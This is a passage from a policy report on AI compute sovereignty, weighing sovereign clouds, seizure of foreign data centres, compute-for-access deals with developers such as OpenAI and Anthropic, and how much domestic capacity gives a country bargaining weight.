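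Microsoft disputes part of this. It told Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, told reporters much the same. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* gives another version, also attributed to the company, in which the ICC itself moved Khan to Proton. The Associated Press (2025) repeated its original account in September.

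In February 2026, Microsoft's vice-president Hugh Milward told the British House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the ICC, not Microsoft, had made the decision to terminate, according to the hearing transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked for the record to be corrected, but restated that it had been in contact with the court throughout.

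Both sides agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account because of the sanctions and that the rest of the court kept its service. They disagree about who disconnected him, which matters for Microsoft's reputation but matters little to a host state, since the sanctions achieved their purpose either way. Google's testimony in Paris was clearer. Its witness confirmed that Nicolas Guillou, an ICC judge also under American sanctions, could not open a Gmail account even as a private individual.

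These cases involve named individuals, so a government should be careful about generalising from them to a whole country. Microsoft probably doesn't want to cut off Europe. The president of Microsoft France told the Assemblée nationale that doing so would be "suicidal" for the company, given how much it has invested there. But the June directive against Anthropic has since shown that a company's wishes have little effect once Washington issues an order.

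### Three ways to own and run a site

Governments that worry about such orders have roughly three choices. They can host an ordinary commercial site, use a "sovereign cloud" that puts foreign technology under local legal safeguards, or have the state or a domestic company own the site.

Sovereign clouds differ widely in who owns them. S3NS, a French company, runs Google's cloud software under the control of the defence group Thales. Google owns 5 per cent and has a non-voting observer's seat. Google places each update on a quarantined server, and Thales alone decides whether to install it. Thales also has access to the code and has promised to maintain the service for twelve months if the updates stop. Orange and Capgemini own a similar company, Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology. Microsoft holds no stake in it.

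Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has European staff and managers and its own copy of the source code, and Amazon promises twelve months' notice before ending any service. But Amazon still owns it, so the notice period may not hold if an American order takes effect immediately. The chairman of a French inquiry asked for a written answer on what would happen if Washington ordered a shutdown, and whether the contracts allowed at least the buildings to be nationalised.

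French law favours the stricter model for sensitive data. American-owned companies cannot get SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security label, as Google has acknowledged, and a bill in the Assemblée nationale would extend the state's rules on sensitive cloud data to local authorities. But S3NS took five years to get the label, in December 2025, and Bleu still lacked it in May. Google's AI services were not due on S3NS until towards the end of 2026.

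| | Foreign-owned commercial site | Sovereign cloud on foreign technology | State-owned or domestically owned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The foreign company, partly from abroad | A local company, or a local subsidiary of the foreign one | A public body or domestic firm |
| What a foreign government can stop | The whole service, at once | Updates, or the whole service if the foreign company still owns it | New chips, parts and foreign software |
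| What remains afterwards | The building and locked machines | The existing software, for perhaps a year | Working machines and open-weight models |
| Who must answer American demands for data | The operator | The operator, if it is under American jurisdiction | Normally nobody, unless the owner has American business |
| Access to closed frontier models | The widest | Whatever the developer and Washington allow | Usually none |

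The last two columns overlap, because American companies also sell software that runs without any connection to them. A customer can buy hardware from a reseller, install Microsoft's Azure Local on it and own the machines outright. Google sells a disconnected version of its cloud that includes AI, mostly to defence and financial customers, and its witness said that nobody can disconnect it because it already runs disconnected. Milward was more cautious in London, saying that Azure Local could run disconnected for a period and for certain kinds of work.

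### What a seizure would capture

Some politicians assume that a state could simply take over a foreign data centre in an emergency. If relations with Washington collapsed, for example, a government could send police into a building where an American developer runs its best model.

A developer would probably see a government seizure coming. In *Is datacentre sovereignty really that important*, a sceptical blog post from June 2026 about British plans, Alderson expects developers to wipe their servers remotely before anyone could seize them. If the weights are encrypted, developers can make them useless by deleting the key, without erasing the disks.

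A readable copy may still exist in the memory of chips that are answering requests. Police who cut the power would lose it, because this kind of memory needs electricity to hold data. It would be better to leave the machines on and first cut the network cables, so that the owner could no longer send commands. Even then, confidential computing may prevent them from reading the copy. This technique keeps data and software encrypted until they are inside the processor, and releases the key only to a machine running the expected software. Microsoft's technology director told the French inquiry that the system blocks itself if the version is wrong. An intelligence service might be able to break this protection with enough time and physical access, but it could not count on doing so.

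If the state obtained the weights, it would still need the software that spreads a large model over many chips, handles requests and filters misuse. Alderson notes that much of this software and the operational machinery around it is located away from the model. A skilled team could build a substitute, since open-weight models need similar software, but this would take time during a crisis.

The hardware would be more useful, but engineers would have to isolate and reset thousands of machines before trusting them, because many servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and reconfigure them remotely. The machines would then begin to fail. Amazon assembles and repairs the servers for its European data centres in Ireland, so France, for example, would need Irish cooperation even for some repairs. American export rules would deter most companies elsewhere from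 supplying parts. The new operator could keep the site running with parts from broken servers, but fewer chips would work each year.

A captured model would soon lose its advantage. Alderson imagines that Britain had seized a developer's site at the start of 2025 and acquired GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7. By June 2026, Alderson writes, open-weight models that run on a fairly powerful laptop were better than either. Egan reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match the captured model after two years with an eighth of the original compute. If the fast followers are six to nine months behind, as Leicht estimates, anyone could download an equivalent even sooner.

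A stolen model would work as well as before, so a ministry could go on using it to translate documents. But an open-weight model could do the same job without a seizure, and the seized chips would be valuable mainly for running such models. The state would have to weigh these gains against everything else it might lose. Alderson argues that a country cut off from frontier models would almost certainly lose most cloud services too, including much of its email, video conferencing and card payments, and that these losses would be more urgent than losing a chatbot.

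### Whether location still counts

Alderson objects more broadly that a site's location gives its host almost nothing, even in peacetime. A data centre in Slough that belongs to an American company serves that company's customers worldwide, and British users get no priority. Alderson recommends that the government sign contracts for computing capacity instead, wherever the machines are. The economic benefits look small too. By Alderson's rough calculation, four buildings in west London that can support 100 megawatts bring the local council about £6 million a year in business rates, and a site of that size may employ only a few dozen people.

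Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that a host does not automatically control the models in a foreign-run data centre, but argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. The host can require foreign cloud providers to work with local partners, keep certain data in the country and pass on expertise. The strength of this hold depends on how much the company would lose by leaving. The building and grid connection cannot be moved. The chips can, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a new 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips as earning nearly $200 million a month, so even a short interruption is expensive. An owner with that much at stake will accept a good deal of inspection and some extra tax.

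Alderson is also too quick to say that a state cannot compel a private operator to favour local users. A parliament can pass a law that gives hospitals or the power grid first claim on capacity within its borders, and an operator that wants to stay will normally obey it. The law would not cover capacity in Virginia, where a contract would be only as reliable as the American government's willingness to let the company honour it. Such a law would help against throttling but not against a cut-off ordered by Washington, however much the company had already invested.

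### Why developers hesitate to place weights abroad

The developers see the host's powers as a risk. A Brookings paper of August 2026, which received funding from Google's philanthropic arm, lists the dangers of building frontier data centres outside the United States. Foreign spies or corrupt employees could steal the weights, sabotage the machines or gain hidden access to the models. The host's laws may compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, much as the CLOUD Act does for American authorities. If many such sites are in one country, its government could use them to put pressure on Washington. The sites may also be within reach of enemy drones.

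Policymakers in Washington also worry about where the technology goes next. In 2024, after Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with the Emirati company G42, the House Select Committee on China reported lawmakers' concern that American technology could end up with the Chinese Communist Party. G42 had cut ties with some Chinese companies, but the Emirati president had since visited China and spoken of closer cooperation on AI. Egan proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies and offering other partners a lower tier of compute.

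Brookings treats the development of new models, including the inference that researchers run during development, as the most sensitive work. Companies routinely serve customers from data centres around the world, so a host is more likely to receive copies of models already on sale than of models still under development.

Governments that want both control and the best models face a difficulty. Local staff with full access, locally held keys and a right to open the machines would all make a site more dependable for the host, but each would also add a way for the developer's model weights to leak. A government that insists on these terms may have to settle for open-weight or older models. To get the newest closed models, it may have to accept sealed machines that its own engineers cannot examine.

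Technology could ease part of the conflict. Egan recommends that Washington promote privacy-preserving methods to address its partners' worries about sovereignty. Confidential computing could in principle hide the developer's weights from the host and the host's data from the developer, but the developer would still decide whether to release the decryption key each time a machine started up.

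## Exchanging sites and electricity for guaranteed access

A government cannot make a foreign developer run models in a local data centre, but it can usually decide whether the data centre gets electricity. Supporters of *compute-for-access*, the exchange of data-centre sites for guaranteed use of the best models, want governments to use that control to hold developers to their promises.

### How the exchange would work

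In *Cut Off*, Leicht describes how a host country could offer good terms to a *hyperscaler*, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that rents out data centres worldwide. Leicht mentions subsidised electricity, or simply a secure supply. Land and fast permits would serve the same purpose. In exchange, the company pays for the building and the chips, and signs a contract promising always to provide frontier capabilities. If it breaks that promise, it loses the power supply to a data centre on which it has spent billions. Leicht accepts that investors will want generous terms for this risk, but expects the two sides to find a middle ground while companies are rushing to win markets and bring chips online.

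Washington might also order a company to restrict access. Leicht argues that American companies with expensive sites abroad would lobby against such an order to protect their revenue from those sites, which would give the host allies in Washington.

In May 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, proposed much the same exchange. Middle powers would build secure data centres in partnership with frontier developers. In return, the middle powers' firms would get the same commercial terms as American firms, and their armed forces would get access comparable to that of the American military. Forethought's proposal relies less on punishment than Leicht's. It calls the deal a win for both sides because a developer with sites abroad can better resist its own government, and cites the US government's threat against Anthropic after the company refused to allow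 mass surveillance with its models. Forethought treats data centres as only one of several levers, which also include heavy use of AI and investment in the developers.

### What the host has to offer

The host needs to offer something the company cannot easily get elsewhere. The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues gives an idea of what different offers are worth. It covers a 100-megawatt site over twelve years and includes an estimate of the site's value afterwards. Scaling it up tenfold gives rough figures for a one-gigawatt site, the size of OpenAI's planned cluster in Abu Dhabi.

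| | 100 MW site in the United States | 1 GW site, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Value over its life cycle | about $10 billion | about $100 billion |
| Monthly revenue at full capacity | nearly $200 million | nearly $2 billion |
| Loss from opening a year late | about $550 million | about $5.5 billion |
| Loss if electricity prices doubled | $441 million | about $4.4 billion |

For a company building a data centre, a faster start is worth more than cheap power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large site takes 22 months to go from approval to its first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany. If Britain matched the Emirates, a company building a gigawatt site in Britain would gain around $5.5 billion. By the same model, the site's lifetime electricity bill is about $4.4 billion at American prices, so even free power would be worth less.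 They think that governments which subsidise electricity for data centres are probably wasting their money, because a site that can get connected is profitable anyway. This is a good reason for a host to offer priority in the grid queue before it offers the subsidised energy that Leicht suggests.

Competition from other countries limits what a host can ask in return. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. The Emirates top the ranking, but their advantage over the United States is only about 3.5 per cent of a site's value, or $3.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. A company that could build the same site in Texas would not accept a guarantee that cost it more than that advantage.

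A company that has run out of places with power can only accept the host's offer or not build at all, so it might give up a large part of the site's $100 billion value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's biggest problem was a lack of power, not a surplus of chips. Compute-for-access depends on power remaining the biggest problem for the companies the host is negotiating with.

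Investors would also want compensation for giving the host the right to cut the power. An investor who saw a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole site would want about $5 billion, nearly all the value of opening a year earlier. A host with a reputation for changing its mind would have to offer more.

### When the threat to cut the power works

The threat of cutting off power deters a company only if it would lose more from the cutoff than it could gain by breaking its promise of access. The company must also believe that the host country would act, and it will not if cutting the power would hurt the country more than losing access.

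Suppose the guarantee reserves a tenth of a one-gigawatt site for the host's own users. At the model's prices, that capacity earns nearly $200 million a month. During a chip shortage, other customers might offer 50 per cent more, so the company could make about $100 million a month more by serving them instead. If the host then cut the power, the company would lose nearly $2 billion a month in revenue and save only its electricity bill, which is less than 5 per cent of revenue in the model. The company would do better to keep its promise if it thought the chance of a power cut was more than about 5 per cent. This makes the host's ability to cut power to a gigawatt site a strong deterrent against breaking the promise for ordinary commercial gain.

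The host's calculation is harder, because cutting the power does not by itself restore access to the models. It helps only if the company then gives in or other companies take the warning seriously. If losing access costs a country $1 billion a month and a power cut has a one-in-four chance of restoring it, the country should cut the power only if doing so costs less than $250 million a month.

The direct costs of shutting down an American data centre would probably be small. Scaling up Alderson's figure for west London gives about £60 million a year in lost local business rates per gigawatt, and the grid could sell the electricity to someone else. The indirect costs could be much larger, because other investors would become nervous and Washington might retaliate. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that the United States has threatened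 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. A government that shut down an American data centre would be unlikely to receive milder treatment.

A site that mostly serves customers abroad is a better bargaining tool than one that the country's own hospitals and banks rely on, because the host can close it without hurting its own people. This conflicts with the aim of sovereign inference, so a government that wants both should serve foreign and domestic users from separate buildings with separate power contracts.

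Some governments cannot easily cut a data centre's power. Officials in the Emirates can instruct state-owned utilities, but in most countries utilities answer to regulators and have to follow set procedures. The contract would need to state the right to disconnect, or the company could sue the government for taking its property. Many companies also avoid the grid queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, which can bring a data centre into operation a year or more sooner. A host that allows this to build quickly weakens its threat to disconnect, because it would have to stop the gas supply or withdraw an environmental permit instead. The largest sites are hard to supply this way, so most operators treat on-site generation as temporary until the grid connection arrives, when the threat may become stronger.

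### Who bears the loss

Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a hyperscaler pays for the site with its own cash. But only the model developer can promise frontier access, and the developer is often a different company. Google is both a hyperscaler and a developer, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from others. If Anthropic broke a promise of access and the host country cut power to an Amazon data center in response, Amazon would be left with the idle chips.

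Amazon might then pressure Anthropic, but a host should not rely on that. A better contract would bind both companies and make the developer compensate the owner if the developer's breach caused the shutdown. Where the cloud company rents its building, as Amazon does in France, a power cut would also hurt the landlord, who had promised nothing and might well be a local firm.

The developer loses more when chips are scarce, because it cannot replace the lost capacity and has to turn away paying customers or slow its research. When chips are plentiful, it can rent machines in another country within days, and the site's owner bears nearly all the loss. The owner also has less to lose by then, because lower rental prices reduce the site's value. In the Carnegie model, a 5 per cent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a site's value. If the same ratio holds when revenue falls, a 30 per cent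 drop in rental prices would halve the value of the gigawatt site to about $50 billion.

A glut would therefore weaken the threat and give companies less reason to want the site. It would also make throttling less likely, so the host would need the guarantee less. But Washington could still restrict a model for security reasons. A host that signs during a shortage, as now, should try to get a term that outlasts the shortage.

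### How the balance shifts after construction

The economist Raymond Vernon called a common pattern in foreign investment the *obsolescing bargain*. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, and governments compete to offer low taxes and long concessions. Once the company has paid for the mine, it cannot move it. The government can then raise taxes or rewrite the contract, and the company will usually accept this as long as it still earns more by staying than by leaving.

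A data centre follows this pattern at first. Before the chips arrive, delaying a gigawatt site by a year costs about $5.5 billion, mostly because the revenue comes later. Once they are installed, a year without power would cost nearly $24 billion in revenue and use up a quarter of the four-year working life assumed in the model. The company could reduce the loss by moving the chips, if the host let them leave and another building had power for them. Even so, the host's threat becomes several times stronger once the machines are running.

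The host's leverage then weakens again, because IT equipment makes up 80 per cent of the investment. If this equipment loses its value evenly over four years and the building keeps its value, the company has 60 per cent of its original investment at stake after two years and 20 per cent after four. A mine can keep its owner in a country for decades, but a data centre's owner has to decide every few years whether to buy new chips for the same building, and can go elsewhere if the host has treated it badly.

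The host also becomes more dependent. Unlike a copper mine, a developer supplies something that the host's ministries and firms need every day. After a few years, the country's software, staff and procedures may rely on one company's models, so losing access would do more harm than it would have when the contract was signed.

Companies can use the short chip cycle to protect themselves by opening a site in phases and waiting to see how the government behaves before ordering chips for the next phase. Phasing also suits a trustworthy host, because each new phase puts more of the company's capital under its jurisdiction. The host should settle the access guarantee before it grants the first grid connection, and tie renewal of the guarantee to each new generation of chips. If it demands more only after the machines are running, it may get what it wants once, but the company may not install the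 next generation there.

### What countries have obtained so far

The agreements that governments have signed are much weaker than the proposal. The best-known series began in May 2025, when OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme connected with its data-centre project, Stargate. OpenAI offered to help build data centres in partner countries, provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to each country and raise money for local start-ups, all in coordination with the US government. The partners would also invest in Stargate's expansion elsewhere. OpenAI did not offer to guarantee access to future models.

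The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The partners include Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42, so cutting the site's power would also damage a project that includes an Emirati firm. OpenAI said the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. Most of its customers may therefore be abroad, which would make it a better bargaining tool than a site for domestic use.

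According to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025), the Emirates agreed to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they put into the Abu Dhabi project. This partly offsets the leverage they gain by hosting compute. They could shut down American companies' equipment in Abu Dhabi, but Washington could freeze Emirati investments of similar value in the United States.

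The published promise on access was modest. Axios reported that the whole population would get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, but OpenAI later clarified that the agreement meant nationwide access and did not include free personal subscriptions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access*. A promise of nationwide access does not specify which model the product will run on, or whether the government can have the newest one when supply is short.

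The Emirates have since obtained something more concrete from the US government. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau moved the country into a more favourable group on 10 July, citing its status as a major defence partner and its commitments to protect American technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this group is generally reserved for close allies, but that some private AI companies in the Emirates still need the bureau's approval through a process it has not yet defined. The change applies to exports such as chips. It does not guarantee access to models, and the Commerce Department can reverse it.

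Chatham House presents the Emirates as having aligned with the United States from a position of strength, trading full independence for privileged access to American AI. That is a fair description of investment and chips. For models, the public record shows that a consumer product is widely available in the Emirates, as it is in many countries that don't host data centers in exchange.

Leicht thinks most Stargate deals are too limited to supply a whole economy, and wants framework agreements that cover both the government's own access and the terms on which private firms buy. Leicht's nearest example was the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, however, the two governments wrote only that they "intend to collaborate" on building AI infrastructure and helping researchers get computing power. The White House's *President Trump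 Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) also lists closer work between the two countries' AI testing institutes and a joint programme on AI for science. ITPro notes that the memorandum is not a treaty and does not bind either side.

Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave separately announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure. The deal then stalled. Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood wrote in late October that the two sides were still stuck on Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules, neither of which concerns data centres. In September the two governments also announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems for defence, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

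Britain has also had trouble with its own side of the exchange. Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer that the British company Nscale was to build in Loughton, Essex, as delays to the grid connection threatened the project (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*, 2026). A government cannot threaten to withdraw power that it has not supplied. The case also shows how easily a company can leave before it has installed the chips.

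The newest agreement contains even less of an exchange. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI and Chile signed a memorandum on using AI in public administration, training civil servants and helping start-ups, with support from the US Commerce Department's AI export programme. The memorandum is non-binding and sets no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Chile has not promised a site, and OpenAI has not promised frontier access. The agreement is a sensible way for OpenAI to win a new market, but it gives Chile no leverage over the company.

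### Whether hosting helped anyone in June 2026

The June directive against Anthropic exempted no host country, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it explicitly covered citizens of allied nations. Australia regained access to Fable 5 at the start of July, but its organisations were still waiting for Mythos 5, according to Information Age.

This is only a partial test of trading compute for access. The Emirates had made their deal with OpenAI, not Anthropic, and no country is known to have held a guarantee for either of the withdrawn models. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are a better test, because OpenAI was behind the Stargate agreements. The small group that got the model first was apparently all American, so hosting a Stargate site does not seem to have given any country early access, although the wait was short.

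A host would also have to word its guarantee carefully. Both Leicht and Forethought ask for parity with American commercial customers. Parity would not have protected a host in either of these cases, because Anthropic switched its two models off for Americans as well, and most American firms also had to wait for GPT-5.6. For protection in such cases, a host would have to ask for parity with the best-treated American customer, a much larger demand that the US government is likely to oppose.

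### Promises a company's own government forbids

A company cannot honor an access guarantee if its own government forbids it to. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with the directive and thought it rested on a misunderstanding, but it complied the same evening. If it had signed an access guarantee with Britain, it would have had to break either the contract or export law. The US government can do far more damage to an American company than any host country can, so the company would obey export law even with a $100 billion site at stake. Many contracts also excuse a party when a new law makes performance illegal, so a court might not consider the refusal a breach.

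The host would then have little reason to carry out its threat to cut the power. In June, Anthropic's older models remained on sale, so a country that cut the power in protest would have risked losing those too. It would also have punished a company that wanted to restore the service. The companies can foresee this, so the threat gives them little extra reason to fight an order from Washington.

This weakens the lobbying argument more than Leicht allows. A restriction on foreign customers costs an American developer revenue wherever its servers are, so the developer already has a motive to lobby against it. A site abroad adds to that motive only if the developer would lose the use of the site. If the order restricted access by nationality, a data centre in Abu Dhabi could still serve Americans, and during a chip shortage the developer could easily fill its capacity. The developer would lose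 the site only if the host cut the power, which the host has good reasons not to do.

Lobbying may still have some effect. Fortune (2026) described intensive talks after the directive, which the government lifted after 18 days. Anthropic's published account attributes the outcome to its improved safeguards and does not mention foreign investments, though companies may have raised them in private. Companies with assets abroad also do not always want the same outcome. Amazon has large investments in Europe, yet a report by its researchers prompted the directive, and rivals whose models stayed on sale could gain customers. Lobbying is more likely to work against a slow, general measure, such as a law giving American firms priority access to AI output, than against a sudden order to one company.

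A guarantee might also help when officials make a request rather than issue an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a company in that position could reply that it had already promised access to an allied government. Officials who still wanted the limits would then have to issue a formal order and explain it to the ally. But a company that depends on Washington for approvals and contracts may prefer to comply with the request. Just Security warns that AI companies' home governments may coerce them into becoming tools of foreign policy. Most such pressure would not come as an order that outsiders could see.

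A host could instead ask a developer to agree in advance to pay compensation if the developer's government stops it from supplying a model. The money would not replace the model, but it could help pay for a weaker one on domestic chips. Compensation would also be easier to enforce than a power cut, because the host could take it from a deposit and leave the site running. The developer would charge for this insurance, and the host could use the price to get an idea of how likely the developer thinks a restriction is.

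Only the US government can promise not to use its own export controls. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to write access guarantees into bilateral agreements, along with the conditions under which either side may suspend them. For instance, Washington could promise to give allied governments notice before a restriction takes effect, or to exempt their security agencies. A later administration could withdraw the promise, but it would have to do so openly. Britain's experience suggests that such an agreement would be hard to get. Washington brought taxes and online safety into a negotiation about technology, and would probably ask for similar concessions again.

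## How much capacity gives a country weight

How much compute a country needs depends on what its government wants to do with it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht said that a country able to offer a developer a gigawatt within one to two years would have a great basis for an access deal. A ministry that only wants to keep a few sensitive systems running at home needs far less. *Datacenter Delusions* describes four levels of domestic capacity, from running a few specialised models to training frontier models. It adds a fifth level, at which a country exports compute.

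### From a few sensitive tasks to frontier training

The lowest level is *specialised inference*, which means running at home only the tasks that are too confidential, important or urgent to send abroad. Leicht advises governments to estimate demand for these tasks first, then spend heavily on protection against spying and sabotage. A few well-guarded sites may be enough.

Running all of a country's inference at home is much harder. Data centres cost more to build and power in most advanced economies than in the United States or the Gulf, so local inference would cost more than imported inference. The government would have to subsidise it or force firms to buy it, and keep paying for new chips. Leicht compares this goal to full energy independence. Nobody knows how much capacity it would take, because models are becoming cheaper to run while people use them more. The difficulty also depends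 on which models a site runs, because open-weight models need less protection against theft than closed ones.

A country might instead want to train narrow models, for instance for its armed forces or for factories whose owners won't send their data abroad. Leicht thinks this could take more or fewer chips than national inference. It may also take different chips, since a small number of the newest ones could suit a specialised training run, while older or cheaper ones can handle much ordinary inference.

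The highest level of domestic capacity is enough compute to train frontier models. Leicht observed in 2025 that every company that had tried to catch up with the leaders, except perhaps xAI, had failed despite heavy spending. The compute required also keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI uses much of this to serve customers, so a developer that only trained models would need less. Even so, a national cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents would have exceeded OpenAI's supply at the end of 2024 but been less than a third of it a year later.

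### Why a medium-sized site may achieve nothing

Leicht's "No Man's Land" is the range in which a country has bought many chips without reaching any of these levels. Buying the chips first and choosing a purpose later is risky because the purposes call for different chips, buildings and security from the start. A cluster of older chips in a lightly guarded building can't easily host closed frontier models, and rebuilding it would take up the years when the chips are most valuable.

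Renting out the spare capacity may not cover the cost either. The best-paid contracts go to operators that can promise large, reliable capacity for years. A government that is still deciding what its site is for cannot promise that, so it would have to sell by the hour, in a market where Leicht had seen prices fall sharply. Prices have since recovered, and Epoch AI reports that rents for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. A medium-sized site is therefore a better investment today than Leicht expected, but it could still become a burden if the chip shortage ends.

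Leicht argues that the shares middle powers can afford are too small to be worth having, even in such an important market, and that voters will stop paying for new chips if the first data centre finds no customers. This seems right for general-purpose sites that the state pays for. It applies less to a site that a hyperscaler finances, where the public may lose little money and mainly gives up electricity and land that others could have used.

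### Whether compute can work like oil

Leicht calls a country that builds far more capacity than it needs, and rents out the rest, an "AI oil state". Such a country could earn a good income. It could also raise prices by restricting world supply, perhaps blaming a power shortage or repairs. In a severe crisis between the United States and China, it could change sides and take its chips with it. It could also rescue rich countries that had neglected AI, much as Qatar could offer Germany gas after Russia attacked Ukraine.

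Leicht uses 5 per cent of world supply as a rough guide to the capacity a country needs for leverage, about the share of oil production that a major oil power controlled in the 2010s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think a single-digit share would be enough to do real harm, if the host could credibly take it offline. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026, so 5 per cent was 1.5 gigawatts. It projects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, when the same share would be over 18 gigawatts.

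Losing 5 per cent of the world's compute would be less serious than losing 5 per cent of its oil, because compute capacity is growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. At that rate, the world adds 5 per cent in a little over two weeks, so losing that share would set users back by about as long. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth will slow to about 25 per cent a year by 2031. The same loss would then set users back nearly three months, so withholding compute could become a stronger threat for any country that still has a large enough share.

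Scarcity gives exporters more leverage. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When buyers are already competing for chips, even a small loss of supply can raise prices for everyone.

The harm would also fall mostly on whoever was using the site. A one-gigawatt data centre would have been more than half of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI has forecast that it will have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. At that size, one gigawatt would be less than a tenth of OpenAI's capacity. If a host wants to influence one developer, its share of that developer's compute therefore matters more than its share of the world's, and both are likely to shrink unless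 the host keeps building.

It is unclear whether a host could credibly threaten to withhold compute. An oil producer can leave oil in the ground and sell it later, but the hours a chip sits idle can't be sold later, so withholding compute costs the owner far more. Most hosts also don't own the chips, since American companies own most of the world's compute. An exporter such as the Emirates, whose company G42 buys chips itself, has more control but needs American permission to buy more. Compute exporters also have no equivalent of OPEC through which to agree on supply cuts.

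An exporter that withheld compute would also damage its own business. In Lokshin's trade model, buyers' trust matters more than cheap electricity, and that trust depends on factors such as stable regulation, credible power contracts and political alignment with the buyer. A government that cut off foreign customers once would lose much of that trust. The threat may work once in an emergency, but a country can't use it regularly to manage prices as OPEC does.

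Leicht thinks an exporter's most lasting asset is the ability to take delivery of chips and get them running quickly. That ability outlasts each generation of hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that it is the main advantage in their comparison of countries.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model the finances of the same 100-megawatt site in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. They add up the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and tax. They assume that customers initially pay $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip and that 70 per cent of the capacity is in use, and they discount future income by about 6 per cent a year. They calculate each case with and without temporary on-site generators and average the results.

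At the American site, a year's delay costs about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices ($441 million), the loss of the usual state tax breaks ($338 million) or a moderate tariff on servers ($172 million). A delay would cost a developer racing against others even more, because the developer would also have less compute for research.

*Time to power*, the wait from a project's approval to its first running chips, is estimated at 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, while Colt took six years to go from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data centre.

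These differences decide much of the ranking. The Emirates come first and the United States second, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth by putting it behind Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would move from fifth to second. War in the Gulf could push the Emirates down to sixth if it lasted long enough to delay construction by a year and raise building and insurance costs.

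Slow construction also reduces a country's weight directly. Europe 2031 estimates that world capacity is growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would more than triple in the 18 months between the American and German timelines. A site that would have held 1 per cent of the world's compute on the American schedule would hold about 0.3 per cent on the German one.

### What the model leaves uncertain

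Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more confident in the trends than in any single figure, partly because companies keep much relevant information private. Their revenue estimates are the least certain because they depend on future chip prices. Their timelines for the United States draw on a catalogue of 23 large sites, but they have only low to moderate confidence in their timelines for other countries. For example, their 39-month estimate for a grid-connected site in India relies mainly on two Colt projects. All the timelines also leave out much of the planning and land permitting before construction, which could add to the gap between countries.

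In the model, a chip earns the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices in January 2026 and found that most countries were within 10 per cent of one another, but South Korean prices were 23 per cent higher. If revenue affected a site's value there as strongly as it does in the American case, the higher prices would add nearly 40 per cent to that value, far more than the country loses by building 16 months more slowly than the United States. The premium may not last once more data centres open, but it suggests that South Korea could attract builders despite its slow grid.

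A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train frontier models today. Bigger sites are harder to connect to the grid, so getting power to the gigawatt site that Leicht recommends could take a country longer than the times given here.

### How large the national programmes are

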